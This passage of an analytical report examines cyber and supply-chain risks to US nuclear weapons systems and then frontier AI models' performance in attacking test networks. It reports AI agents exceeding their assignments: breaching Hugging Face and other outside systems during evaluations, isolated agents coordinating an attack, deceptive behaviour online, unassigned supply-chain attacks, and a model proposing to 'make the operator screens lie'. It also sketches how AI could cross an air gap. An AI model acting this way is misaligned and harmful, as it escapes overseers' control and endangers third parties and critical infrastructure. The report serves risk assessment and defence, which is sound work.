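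The Air Force is more optimistic. Its *Delivering deterrence* (2026) promises a new Milestone B decision by the end of 2026 and initial operational capability in the early 2030s. It also told Stars and Stripes (2026) that it had made "tremendous progress" since the GAO's reports and that the missile could fly in 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (May 2026) reported that the Pentagon had requested $4.6 billion for the programme for fiscal year 2027, most of it for development and testing.

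No official finding on Sentinel's cybersecurity from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public; the closest is the GAO's criticism of the software. ExchangeMonitor's *Sentinel software development “slower than anticipated,” GAO says* (2026) reports that programme officials doubted whether the contractor could finish the software on time. The delay doesn't mean the software is insecure, though a team that is running late may be tempted to shorten security testing. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Officials Tout Digital Tools, Cyber Focus for New Sentinel ICBM*, officials have said that the Air Force and Northrop Grumman are spending billions on cybersecurity and digital modelling, but this doesn't show that the work has been effective.

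The changeover is itself a risk. GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025) found that the Air Force had planned the move from the Minuteman III to its replacement without deciding how to manage the risks. The Air Force agreed to write a risk management plan and hoped to finish it in 2026. The Minuteman III may have to stay in service until 2050, when it will be 80 years old. For years, technicians would have to maintain both an old network with scarce parts and a new one with unfamiliar software. Contractors would be working near both networks, so a careless or dishonest person would have more opportunities to cause harm than with only one.

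### Efficiency against resilience

Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, offers a way to compare the two designs. She argues that researchers have paid too little attention to the shape of nuclear networks. A network with a few large hubs is quick and easy to control, but losing one hub can bring down much of it. A network with many small nodes and several paths between them can still work after losing many of them, but it is slower to coordinate or more expensive. She also distinguishes networks that carry only nuclear traffic from those that carry conventional military traffic as well. Together, the two distinctions give four types of network, each with different dangers.

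| Traffic | Few large hubs, few paths | Many small nodes, many paths |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional together | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
| Nuclear kept separate | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |

An attacker would be more tempted to use nuclear weapons deliberately if it were confident that knocking out a hub would prevent retaliation. Inadvertent use could follow if one side attacked a hub during a conventional war and the other mistook the attack for the start of a nuclear strike. Accidental use means that nobody decided to use a weapon.

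The 2010 outage suggests that a Minuteman squadron falls short of the most resilient box in Schneider's scheme. The squadron has a separate network and five centres that can each control fifty missiles, but those centres depended on one shared line. Anyone applying the scheme therefore has to count the paths that can fail independently, which is hard to do from a diagram. Wider digital links could give Sentinel more such paths, but they could also mix nuclear with conventional traffic, which would move Sentinel up the table towards inadvertent or accidental use.

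Schneider considers cables the most secure way to send orders, since an attacker needs physical access to them, although they are inflexible. Command posts are the hardest to hack and the most dangerous to lose. She worries most about attacks that alter data, because operators who stop trusting one screen may stop trusting all of them. The crews at F.E. Warren faced a mild version of this when their screens showed only that fifty missiles were "down".

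Her scheme is a set of hypotheses, not measurements of any real launch network. Some of the evidence she cites is reassuring, because people in war games and past false alarms were very cautious about responding with nuclear weapons. She recommends that governments either build duplicate hubs, which is safer but more expensive, or defend the existing ones better, which is cheaper but riskier because it depends on the defenders succeeding. Sentinel's extra defences follow the second approach, but it is not publicly known how far its design also follows the first.

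### Other nuclear states

Almost all of this evidence concerns the United States. Borja and Ramana describe public information on US missiles as greatly limited, and far less is available about launch networks in Russia, China or the other nuclear states. Schneider identifies the satellite navigation systems that Russia and China use and notes that a 2022 North Korean law threatens a pre-emptive nuclear strike, but she does not describe how these countries' launch centres connect to their missiles.

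Faults in the American network have become known through auditors, congressional hearings and a press that reported the loose circuit card, so the lack of known faults in these countries does not show that their networks are better. Blair asked whether a foreign agent could launch one country's missiles against another, and answered, "We don't know." Even if the United States isolated its own missiles perfectly, a weakness in another country's network could still endanger it.

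## Suppliers, parts and software in the US warhead complex

The warheads on the Minuteman III missile have no standing network link, but their parts still come through a supply chain. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the US Department of Energy, is responsible for designing, building and maintaining the country's warheads. It hires contractors to run its eight laboratories and factories, and they rely on thousands of subcontractors. A compromised part or program from any of these firms could enter an isolated system without an intruder, because the system's owner orders it and brings it in.

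Staff can ban USB drives or remove a forgotten cable, but they need parts and software, and they can install a tampered item while following the rules. An air gap still limits what that item can do, because it blocks any instructions from the item's makers. It doesn't stop code or hardware that needs no instructions, such as Stuxnet's sabotage program.

### From the drawing to the stockpile

A new electronic part usually begins at Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos or Sandia, the three laboratories that design the weapons' components, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023). Engineers with security clearances review one another's designs. This review matters because a harmful change in a design file would appear in every part made from it, and each part would still match its drawing.

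The contractor running the site decides what to make and what to buy. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025), an audit of risks to the industrial base, describes how contractors screen suppliers. They routinely check them with commercial risk software, and at least one contractor keeps scorecards on its suppliers and tells them which weaknesses to fix. If a supplier looks too risky, the contractor may find another. Contractors also advise the government committee that reviews foreign purchases of American companies, and NNSA can legally exclude suppliers that pose a significant risk. But if only one company makes an essential component, the contractor and NNSA may decide to accept the risk.

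This screening examines the company more than the part. It can reveal that a supplier has a new foreign owner or can't meet demand, but it may miss tampering that an honest, healthy company doesn't know about.

Most non-nuclear parts come from the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri. Honeywell, which runs the plant, says the site produces about 85% of the non-nuclear components used in national defence systems. The plant's supplier page, *Welcome to the KCNSC*, puts its purchases at more than $750 million a year. Inspectors check deliveries and test products before they leave. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022), data from test equipment helps NNSA decide whether to accept a part, certify a weapon and trust the stockpile's reliability. This equipment needs as much protection as the parts, because much of it is custom-built and one of a kind, and staff might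 have no second machine to check a false result against.

The Pantex Plant in Texas assembles the weapons. NNSA later takes some apart and tests their components, and it flies test versions that contain no live nuclear explosive. These checks, which NNSA calls surveillance, are good at finding corrosion, ageing and manufacturing faults, but they are less likely to find a deliberate change that stays inactive under test conditions.

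A tampered part that passed every check would be more likely to make a weapon fail than to set it off. Nuclear Enterprise Assurance, NNSA's programme against such sabotage, addresses acts that could prevent authorised use or make a weapon less reliable. Both threaten the "always" half of the always/never requirement. To cause an unauthorised detonation, the part would also have to defeat safety devices that designers made independent of one another.

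### Which protections were missing

GAO's 2022 audit examined whether NNSA followed six basic practices for managing cyber risk: assigning responsibilities, having a risk strategy, keeping policies current, assessing risks across the organisation, listing the protections that its systems can share, and planning continuous monitoring. The auditors compared documents with federal guidance and interviewed staff at all eight sites. Their findings concern how well NNSA had organised its defences. They did not try to break into any systems, so a missing document doesn't prove that a system was open to attack.

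| Type of system | Examples | Practices fully in place at NNSA in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary information technology | Design computers, supercomputers | 4 of 6 |
| Operational technology | Machine tools, testers, building controls | 0 of 6 |
| Nuclear weapons information technology | Electronics in warheads and equipment that connects to them | 1 of 6 |

For ordinary computing systems, all seven site contractors fully met three of the practices. None had a complete plan for continuous monitoring, and NNSA's own plan did not cover supply-chain risk.

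The factories were in a worse position because NNSA was managing their production equipment under rules for office computers, even though industrial machines often lack passwords, encryption or error logs. NNSA had begun a separate initiative for this equipment in 2018, but three years later officials said it was still in its "inception" phase. They estimated that the sites had more than 200,000 pieces of this equipment, including about 46,000 at Kansas City.

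GAO's other main concern was subcontractors' cybersecurity. NNSA does not check it directly but requires the site contractors to do so. All seven contractors said they wrote security terms into their subcontracts. Three of them, at Kansas City, Los Alamos and the Nevada test site, said they had no contractual duty to monitor whether subcontractors complied. Kansas City's representatives said their budget was tight and they concentrated on protecting NNSA's systems, not their suppliers'. Los Alamos did request security plans and gave priority to subcontractors with access to classified networks or sensitive information. Nevada said subcontractors had to do sensitive work on the site's computers, but it gave the auditors no documents to support this.

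Kansas City's choice makes sense if the main worry is an intruder in NNSA's own network, but it leaves suppliers largely responsible for preventing tampering at their own sites. Subcontractors had already proved vulnerable to criminals. In May 2021 ransomware hit Sol Oriens, a research firm working for an NNSA contractor, and according to press reports the attackers published invoices and project descriptions. The company said it had no sign that the attack involved classified information.

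NNSA officials were more reassuring about the weapons themselves. They told GAO in 2023 that older designs, such as the W78 and the original W76, contain little information technology that is at risk. Newer weapons, expected to begin entering the stockpile after 2030, may contain more. The claim about older weapons is plausible because their designers had few digital parts to use. But it comes from preliminary reviews by the agency responsible for the weapons, which was still in the early stages of writing up the results. NNSA also had no realistic model of how someone might attack its weapons, though it was developing one.

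By May 2023 NNSA had neither an official definition of nuclear weapons information technology nor an inventory of it. It had detailed records of every component in its weapons, but no list of which components carried cyber risk. Most sites had chosen a single industrial system to assess as a learning exercise, and one assessment could take up to a year. Only Nevada had assessed every system behind its most critical capability. If Kansas City assessed 100 pieces of equipment a year, its 46,000 would take 460 years. The plant could group similar machines, but it would still have to choose which to assess first and leave most of them until much later.

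### Three recommendations still open

GAO now lists all nine recommendations it made in 2022 as implemented. NNSA wrote a cyber strategy for its weapons in September 2023. A year later it revised its main directive, which now requires site contractors to monitor all their subcontractors and makes this part of their annual evaluation. The revision makes the duty clear to the three contractors that had not thought they had it.

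Some of these closures show less progress than they seem to. For industrial equipment, GAO had asked NNSA only to identify the money and staff it needed, and closed the recommendation after seeing a business case from February 2024. That closure doesn't show that all six practices are now in place in the factories. GAO had also asked for a rule requiring outsiders to verify the cybersecurity of contractors and subcontractors. Its explanation for closing that recommendation describes monitoring programmes approved by NNSA officials but doesn't mention outside verification.

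The 2023 report made no recommendations. GAO still lists both recommendations from the 2025 audit as open, so NNSA has not yet satisfied the auditors that it clearly tells Congress what its main industrial risks are and what it needs to deal with them. The plan NNSA sent Congress for fiscal year 2025 had more than 200 pages, but the appendix on the industrial base filled less than four. The plan mentioned seven of the eight risks that officials considered most important, but it called none of them priorities and explained for only three how NNSA would reduce them. NNSA says it will include more information in a classified appendix.

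In a separate audit of the explosives programme, GAO recommended that NNSA finish a policy for reviewing the risks of individual suppliers. That recommendation is also open, bringing the number of open recommendations about the supply base to at least three.

The risks in the public part of the 2025 audit mostly concern shortages, such as scarce equipment and dependence on foreign minerals. Shortages can also increase the risk of tampering, because a buyer who can't get a part from the usual source may turn to an unfamiliar seller or have to rely on a doubtful one. NNSA's contractors have bought some materials in bulk, which reduces this pressure but also means that a single bad batch could supply production for years.

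### SolarWinds and SharePoint

NNSA was among the victims of two large hacking campaigns, one that spread through a supplier's software update and another that exploited flaws in a supplier's product. In the first campaign, in 2020, hackers added malicious code to an update for network-management software from SolarWinds, a Texas company. The US government later confirmed that the hackers worked for Russia's foreign intelligence service. They had entered SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, and they added the code before the company signed the update, so customers who checked the signature found nothing wrong. SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers might be affected.

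A spokeswoman said in the Department of Energy's *DOE Update on Cyber Incident Related to Solar Winds Compromise* (2020) that investigators had found the malware only on business networks. She said it had not affected essential national security functions, including NNSA's, and that the department had disconnected the vulnerable software. *‘This is bad.’ Hacking chaos engulfs FERC, DOE, Microsoft* (Vasquez and Sobczak, 2020) says the campaign reportedly also hit the Sandia and Los Alamos laboratories. It quotes a security executive, Bryson Bort, who thought it "highly unlikely" that the hackers had moved from unclassified to classified networks.

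The department made its statement within days of the campaign becoming public, while the investigation was still under way, so it is weak evidence about what investigators found later. The malware's design is a better reason to doubt that it did much on isolated networks, because it contacted its makers over the internet and waited for instructions. If a technician had carried the same update into an air-gapped network, the malware would have entered with it, but the hackers could not have used it.

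The 2025 campaign exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint, which organisations use to store and share documents. Three Chinese groups were exploiting the flaws as early as 7 July, according to Salem's *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (2025). The Energy Department said the attacks began to affect it on 18 July, a day before Microsoft released its fixes, so even prompt patching would not have prevented them. The department's press secretary confirmed the breach of NNSA's network, according to Cyber Daily's *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) quotes an unnamed source as saying that the attackers were not known to have compromised any sensitive or classified information.

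Three months later the trade publication CSO Online reported that the hackers had entered the Kansas City plant. Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws* reproduces part of the report, which suggests that either Chinese state hackers or Russian criminals were responsible. It dates the intrusion to August, but July seems more likely, because federal responders were at the plant by early August. No public account says the intruders reached production equipment or classified networks. The National CIO Review's *U.S. Nuclear Supply Chain Exposed in Cyberattack on Key Facility* warns that the government already uses some protections for office computers that it is still developing for industrial systems.

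The Energy Department said only a very small number of systems were affected, partly because it had moved much of its work to Microsoft's cloud. The flaws were in servers that customers run themselves. An isolated network can't use a public cloud, so it has to run its own servers, which keep such flaws until someone carries in a fix. In the meantime, outsiders could not reach those servers, but malware already inside the network could.

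Isolation held in both campaigns, as far as is publicly known. The hackers could still have found orders, delivery dates and suppliers' names in business systems, which would be as useful to an attacker as the supplier list in the leaked Kudankulam files.

### How XZ Utils came to trust a stranger

SolarWinds' attackers broke into the company, but the person who targeted XZ Utils waited to be given access. XZ Utils is a free set of data-compression programs included in most versions of the Linux operating system. One unpaid developer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him small, useful improvements.

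In the spring of 2022, other accounts that nobody had heard of complained about slow progress and urged Collin to share control. He replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Jia Tan gradually took over more of the work and by March 2023 was publishing releases. In February 2024, 28 months after the first contribution, Jia Tan released a version with a back door that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on certain Linux computers over the internet. Jia Tan had disguised part of the harmful code as test data and included the script that activated it in the release package, but not in the public source code that volunteers normally read.

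Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the back door because remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He announced it on 29 March 2024, when the code had reached mainly test versions of Linux. Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan, but many specialists suspect a state because of the patience and skill involved.

A background check on the supplier would have revealed little, because there was no company or contract to examine and Jia Tan had a two-year record of good work. Comparing the release package with the public source code would have helped much more. An air gap would have made this back door useless, because an attacker had to connect from outside to use it. But the same method could deliver code that acts by itself, and the isolated network's owner would install it as a routine update.

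Waiting three months before installing updates would also have avoided the bad version, which was public for only 34 days. But delay had left the Davis-Besse nuclear plant with the flaw that the Slammer worm used. And a three-month wait would not have protected a SolarWinds customer, because that campaign ran from at least March 2020 until December. The best compromise is probably to test urgent fixes on a separate machine and install them quickly, but wait before installing ordinary updates.

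### Searching a chip for changes

Hardware is harder to inspect than software because a modern chip has too many parts for anyone to check by eye. Endres Puschner and colleagues, from research institutes in Germany and Belgium, measured how well automated inspection works in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). They used four real chips from successive manufacturing generations, with nominal feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Producing altered chips would have been expensive, so one team made small changes to copies of the design files. The other team photographed the chips with an electron microscope and used software to find places where the chips differed from the files.

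The inspectors found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all in the 28-nanometre chip, the newest of the four types. The software also raised about 500 false alarms while checking 1.5 million cells, the small building blocks of a chip. That is a low rate per cell, but only about 7% of the alarms were real, and a person would have to look into the rest.

Chips made with older manufacturing technology seem easier to inspect, which helps with warheads because their designers tend to choose proven parts over the newest ones. Sandia also makes some of the specialised chips for nuclear weapons in its own factory, so NNSA has trustworthy design files to compare them with. The manufacturer of a commercial chip may refuse to hand over those files. Comparing a chip with its design files also can't detect a change made to the design before production, because the two would still match.

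Inspection of this kind destroys the chip, so a buyer can only check samples. If a factory alters the design it prints, every chip in the batch will carry the change, and examining one chip gives a good chance of finding it. Sampling works much worse if someone swaps individual chips during shipping. If 1 chip in 100 is a substitute and inspectors examine five, they have only about a 4.5% chance of finding one, even if they recognise 37 of every 40 substitutes they examine. Sealed packages and a record of everyone who has handled the parts protect against substitution better than inspection does.

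### What AI changes for buyers and attackers

Suppliers increasingly use AI to write software, including programs for machine tools and testers. One danger is that AI models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. An attacker can publish a harmful package under an invented name and wait for someone to install it. For *We Have a Package for You!*, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues (2025) had 16 AI models write 576,000 code samples and found that about a fifth of the packages the models recommended did not exist. The share was about 5% for commercial models, and today's models are far stronger than those in the study. A factory that allows only packages from an approved list would block these harmful packages however often models recommend them.

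AI creates a harder problem by letting a small supplier produce more code than its engineers can read. This is happening while NNSA develops its next warheads, which may contain more digital technology than the old ones. The code in the warhead itself is probably short and will go through years of testing. The many ordinary programs around it, such as those that design parts, run machines and record test results, are more exposed. AI coding tools are also bought from outside, and someone could tamper with them.

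AI makes some forms of tampering easier. Jia Tan spent more than two years on one project, but an AI could contribute good work to hundreds of projects under different names, keeping most of those identities in reserve in case an opportunity came up. AI agents have already carried out supply-chain attacks in simulations. AI could also help design a small change to a chip, but someone would still have to introduce it at a factory or swap the parts in transit, at the same risk of arrest as before.

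AI also helps defenders. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems searched large open-source programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. Together they found 54 of 70 and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs. The planted flaws imitated ordinary programming errors, so the result is weaker evidence that AI can find code an attacker has carefully disguised, but newer models should do better at both. Similar tools could compare every software release with its public source code, a tedious job that people skip, and could identify false alarms raised by chip inspection.

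Whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI probably depends on who has access to the source code and designs. NNSA can demand both from its direct contractors, and has years to examine a warhead's software before the weapon enters service. An outside attacker would see much less. But classified designs can't go to a commercial AI service, so NNSA would have to run its inspection models on its own closed networks. The advantage shifts toward attackers further down the supply chain, where a small firm that makes one circuit board may have no security staff or AI inspection, and may buy software from sellers NNSA has never heard of.

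AI could also help NNSA finish its inventory. A model could use manuals, purchase records and network data to draft a list of the digital parts in 46,000 machines far faster than assessment teams can. Engineers would still have to inspect the important machines, since purchase records do not show what a supplier's technician changed during a repair.

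## Frontier AI in tests on closed networks

To sabotage an isolated system, an attacker needs a way in and the skill to do damage once inside. In 2026 several organisations tested how much of that skill frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, have. They placed the models in or beside a test network, gave them a goal and watched how far they got. The models did very well, and their scores rose quickly during the year. But the testers provided the way in, so the results are much better evidence about networks with a live connection than about networks behind an air gap.

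### Booz Allen's imitation factory

Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting firm with many military and intelligence clients, ran the test that most resembles an attack on an industrial plant and published the study on 6 October 2026. At its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, it built an isolated network that imitated a factory, with hundreds of office and industrial devices, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*. The devices included industrial controllers, operators' screens, a motor with its drive, and a robotic arm, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek report on the study. The network had separate office, intermediate and production zones. Booz Allen used two frontier models, which it has not named.

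The two accounts differ slightly on how much help the models had. In both, the operators told the models where the network's boundaries lay and gave them no source code or engineering documents. InfoCom adds that the models also received general directions. A human had to approve any action with a physical effect and, according to InfoCom, every use of a security flaw. Such approval can filter out poor choices, so the models might have done worse without it.

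The models met all eight objectives Booz Allen had set. One run took just over 16 minutes to get from the first break-in at the network's edge to actions in the control zone. In another, a model found the robotic arm and moved it within minutes. Attacks this fast leave human defenders very little time. By comparison, security teams needed several hours just to inspect the sites when fifty Minuteman missiles stopped responding in 2010.

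In one run, a model tried to change what the operators saw but first edited the wrong version of their display. When the screens did not change, it found the right version and took over the control room's display. It also found that a single gateway had trusted connections to 14 industrial devices, including every controller it had identified. The model wrote that it could send those controllers commands and "make the operator screens lie", the combination that Stuxnet had used against the valves at Natanz. *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, cautions that the model only inferred this ability and did not deceive a real operator about a real process.

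Firewalls, separate zones and security software slowed the models, and sometimes stopped them until they found another route. One controller did not accept a stop command at first. In one run, a motor's local-control setting prevented a remote start. If only someone at the machine can change such a setting, it protects that machine much as an air gap would, even when the rest of the network is compromised.

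The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own commands, which many industrial machines obey without checking who sent them. A skilled engineer could have done the same, but the models were faster, combining in one run work that would normally take several specialists days. Because the models relied mostly on these weaknesses, the test is weak evidence about equipment that does check its commands, such as a missile that requires valid codes.

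Booz Allen has a commercial interest in alarming results. A month before the industrial study, it released *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), which tested 18 American and Chinese models, alongside Guile, a product that lures attacking AI towards false targets. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*, the firm says its counter-AI methods reduced attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Hamilton, OpenAI Team Up to Accelerate Secure AI* describes the firm's partnership with the AI developer OpenAI. *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack* (Capra, Forbes and colleagues, 2026), published in the firm's magazine, presents isolation as the old way to protect industrial equipment and promotes "zero trust", which means checking every user and device instead of trusting those already inside the network.

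The firm chose both the factory and the objectives, and nobody has independently repeated the test. None of this makes the results wrong, and they fit what others have found. The US government now has somewhere to repeat the test. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) introduces Stormbreaker, a testbed for AI in power systems and other industrial settings, which the department developed with the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory.

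### Britain's test networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has no product to sell and publishes more about its failures. One of its test networks, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company and takes 32 steps to take over, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model has access to the network from the start, and nobody defends the network. A second network, "Cooling Tower", includes industrial equipment.

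In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that a model from the AI company Anthropic was the first to solve all of The Last Ones. The model failed at Cooling Tower, but it got stuck among the office computers, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial machines. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had solved both.

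| Test network | Reported in 2026 | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | April | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| Cooling Tower | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
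| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, the newer one would still finish at least this far ahead by luck about 18% of the time. Solving Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, because no model had solved it before.

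Small differences in per-step reliability also lead to large differences in success rate over a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the run, a 30% success rate would require the model to get each step right about 96.3% of the time, and a 60% rate about 98.4%. In real runs, the model can detect a failed step and try again, so it can reach the same success rates with lower per-step reliability.

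AISI planted weaknesses in the first two networks but not in the third, Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a company network with a security design reviewed by specialists and no intentional route to a break-in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network had separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a dedicated computer for administrators. The models started with a connection but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research section.

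AISI had spent five months on Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, or about $11 an hour. It succeeded in all twelve completed runs, which gives 95% confidence that its true success rate on this network is above roughly 78%.

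AISI found that the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier networks. This matters for unusual equipment, where an attacker can't rely on a published list of flaws. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, so the change came within a few months.

AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work. The network was small, had no users, and lacked some recent security fixes. It ran automatic protection software, but no security team was monitoring it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the results do not show that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thought Zero Energy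 might be more secure than many real company networks, and that it was possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

### When the testers' own isolation failed

Zero Energy was also easier to enter than AISI had intended, because a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the internet was off throughout, so the mistake had no consequences outside the test. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in its next version and to test models from both outside and inside the network.

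In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They gained access to its production database, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents were communicating with one another and about 700 joined the attack. The isolation that failed was enforced by software, so the agents did not have to cross a physical air gap.

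ITPro also reported that four versions of Anthropic's Claude breached outside systems. In July 2026 the Anadolu Agency reported that three organisations were affected during evaluations that a misconfiguration had left open to the internet. According to the NCSC, its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, responded to such incidents in an August statement. He described unsanctioned actions and, in some cases, deceptive behaviour by models on the open internet, and warned that detecting such behaviour afterwards would not be enough.

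OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI employ specialists in containing AI, and were working on networks built for testing it. If they make configuration mistakes, a nuclear site that relies on software settings should expect to make some too. The case of South Korea's defence ministry had already shown that a supposedly isolated network can stay connected without its owners noticing. The difference in 2026 is that an AI agent can search for such a connection continuously and use it before anyone has reviewed the settings.

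An agent may also attack targets it was not asked to attack. In September 2026, The Next Web reported on simulated AISI tests of an early version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. No real supplier was involved, and the test environment may have made this route unusually attractive. The result is still worrying for isolated systems because they depend on files from their suppliers.

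### What the tests leave out

No test described here required a model to cross a true air gap. AISI's models started with a network connection, and Booz Allen's started at the edge of a network they could reach. A test of a real crossing would have to leave the model outside with no connection and check whether it could get a person, a hardware component or a file to carry its code in. That would involve deceiving or recruiting people, which researchers have measured only in separate persuasion experiments.

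The models also worked on equipment that resembled things they already knew. Much of the world's industrial hardware has public manuals, and its owners discuss it online. A missile launch network may use custom hardware with secret documentation, so a model couldn't look up what its signals mean. It might work out some of them by experiment, as the Astra models did, but experiments on live launch equipment could cause faults that bring technicians to the site.

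Forescout, a security company, encountered a mild form of this problem on an ordinary industrial controller whose software was not public. Its researchers successfully used AI to adapt a known attack from one controller to another, but they had to contribute a great deal themselves, and the last stage cost more than $500 in AI fees. When they tried to go further, they permanently disabled the device, according to TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*. A state could easily afford the fees, but ruining a controller at a nuclear site would be a bigger problem because it would alert the operators, and the attacker might have only one chance.

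Planning also proved easier than execution. The security company Frenos gave ten models information about simulated water and power systems and asked for attack plans. The three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. But models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. Assuming access is the most serious error in a plan to attack an air-gapped system, because gaining access is the hardest part.

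Knowledge of the physical process is a further obstacle. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an intrusion at an Israeli food producer in which the attacker destroyed a refrigeration system's compressors by changing its valve settings. Sending a command to an industrial controller is easy, but the attacker also had to know which commands would break the machine. Books and manuals contain much of this knowledge for refrigeration, so a model can supply it. The Booz Allen models needed less of it because moving a robotic arm under supervision doesn't require knowing how to wreck a process.

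The tests also lacked alert defenders. AISI did not penalise its models for setting off alarms in the early networks, and nobody responded to alarms in Zero Energy. A security team could disconnect a suspicious computer, change passwords or shut down a link while the model was still working. A team that watches around the clock would have a reasonable chance of noticing something during GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours, but not during Booz Allen's run of 16 minutes. A nuclear weapons network might be better guarded than a company's, but its staff would also have to distinguish an attack from the routine faults of old equipment.

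Outside tests, an attacker used commercial AI for much of the technical work in a campaign against Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. The AI identified a management interface at a water utility as a possible route to the control systems, but investigators found no evidence that the attacker had reached them. Attackers have also disrupted water utilities in at least seven American states and stopped a British gas-turbine plant for four days, but according to Help Net Security, nobody has publicly attributed those incidents to AI. The public record therefore has very few clear cases of AI helping attackers find their way around in an attack that caused physical damage.

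### Working without a link home

In the tests, the frontier models presumably ran on large computers outside the simulated companies and factories, and sent commands in. They could see the result of each command before choosing the next. Malware behind an air gap cannot get such quick guidance from outside. It has to carry an AI with it, exchange messages by some slow route, or follow instructions its makers wrote in advance.

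A rough calculation shows how hard it would be to bring the AI along. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training has set. Whoever holds the weights and has enough computing power can run the model. A model with 1.05 trillion weights, stored at 4 bits each, needs

1.05 × 10^12 × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 525 × 10^9 bytes,

or about 525 gigabytes (GB), before counting the working memory it uses while running. A large USB drive could hold that much, and at 100 megabytes a second the copying would take about an hour and a half. Running the model is the real difficulty. Seven AI processors with 80 GB of memory each would just hold it, and no old control computer has anything similar.

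| Number of weights | Memory at 4 bits each | Computer that could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.5 GB | Almost any recent desktop computer |
| 8 billion | 4 GB | An ordinary office computer |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | A powerful workstation |
| 1.05 trillion | 525 GB | A specialised AI server |

An engineer's laptop at a nuclear plant could therefore hold a small model, though the controllers beside the machinery could not. The model would also run slowly. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the computer has to read all of an ordinary model's weights from memory. A computer that reads 50 GB a second can therefore produce at most about 12 tokens a second with a 4 GB model. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, which would take 70 days at that speed. This estimate is probably too high, since much of the total was probably input, which is quicker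 to process. But the computer's fan would still run for weeks, and its user would probably notice that it had become slow.

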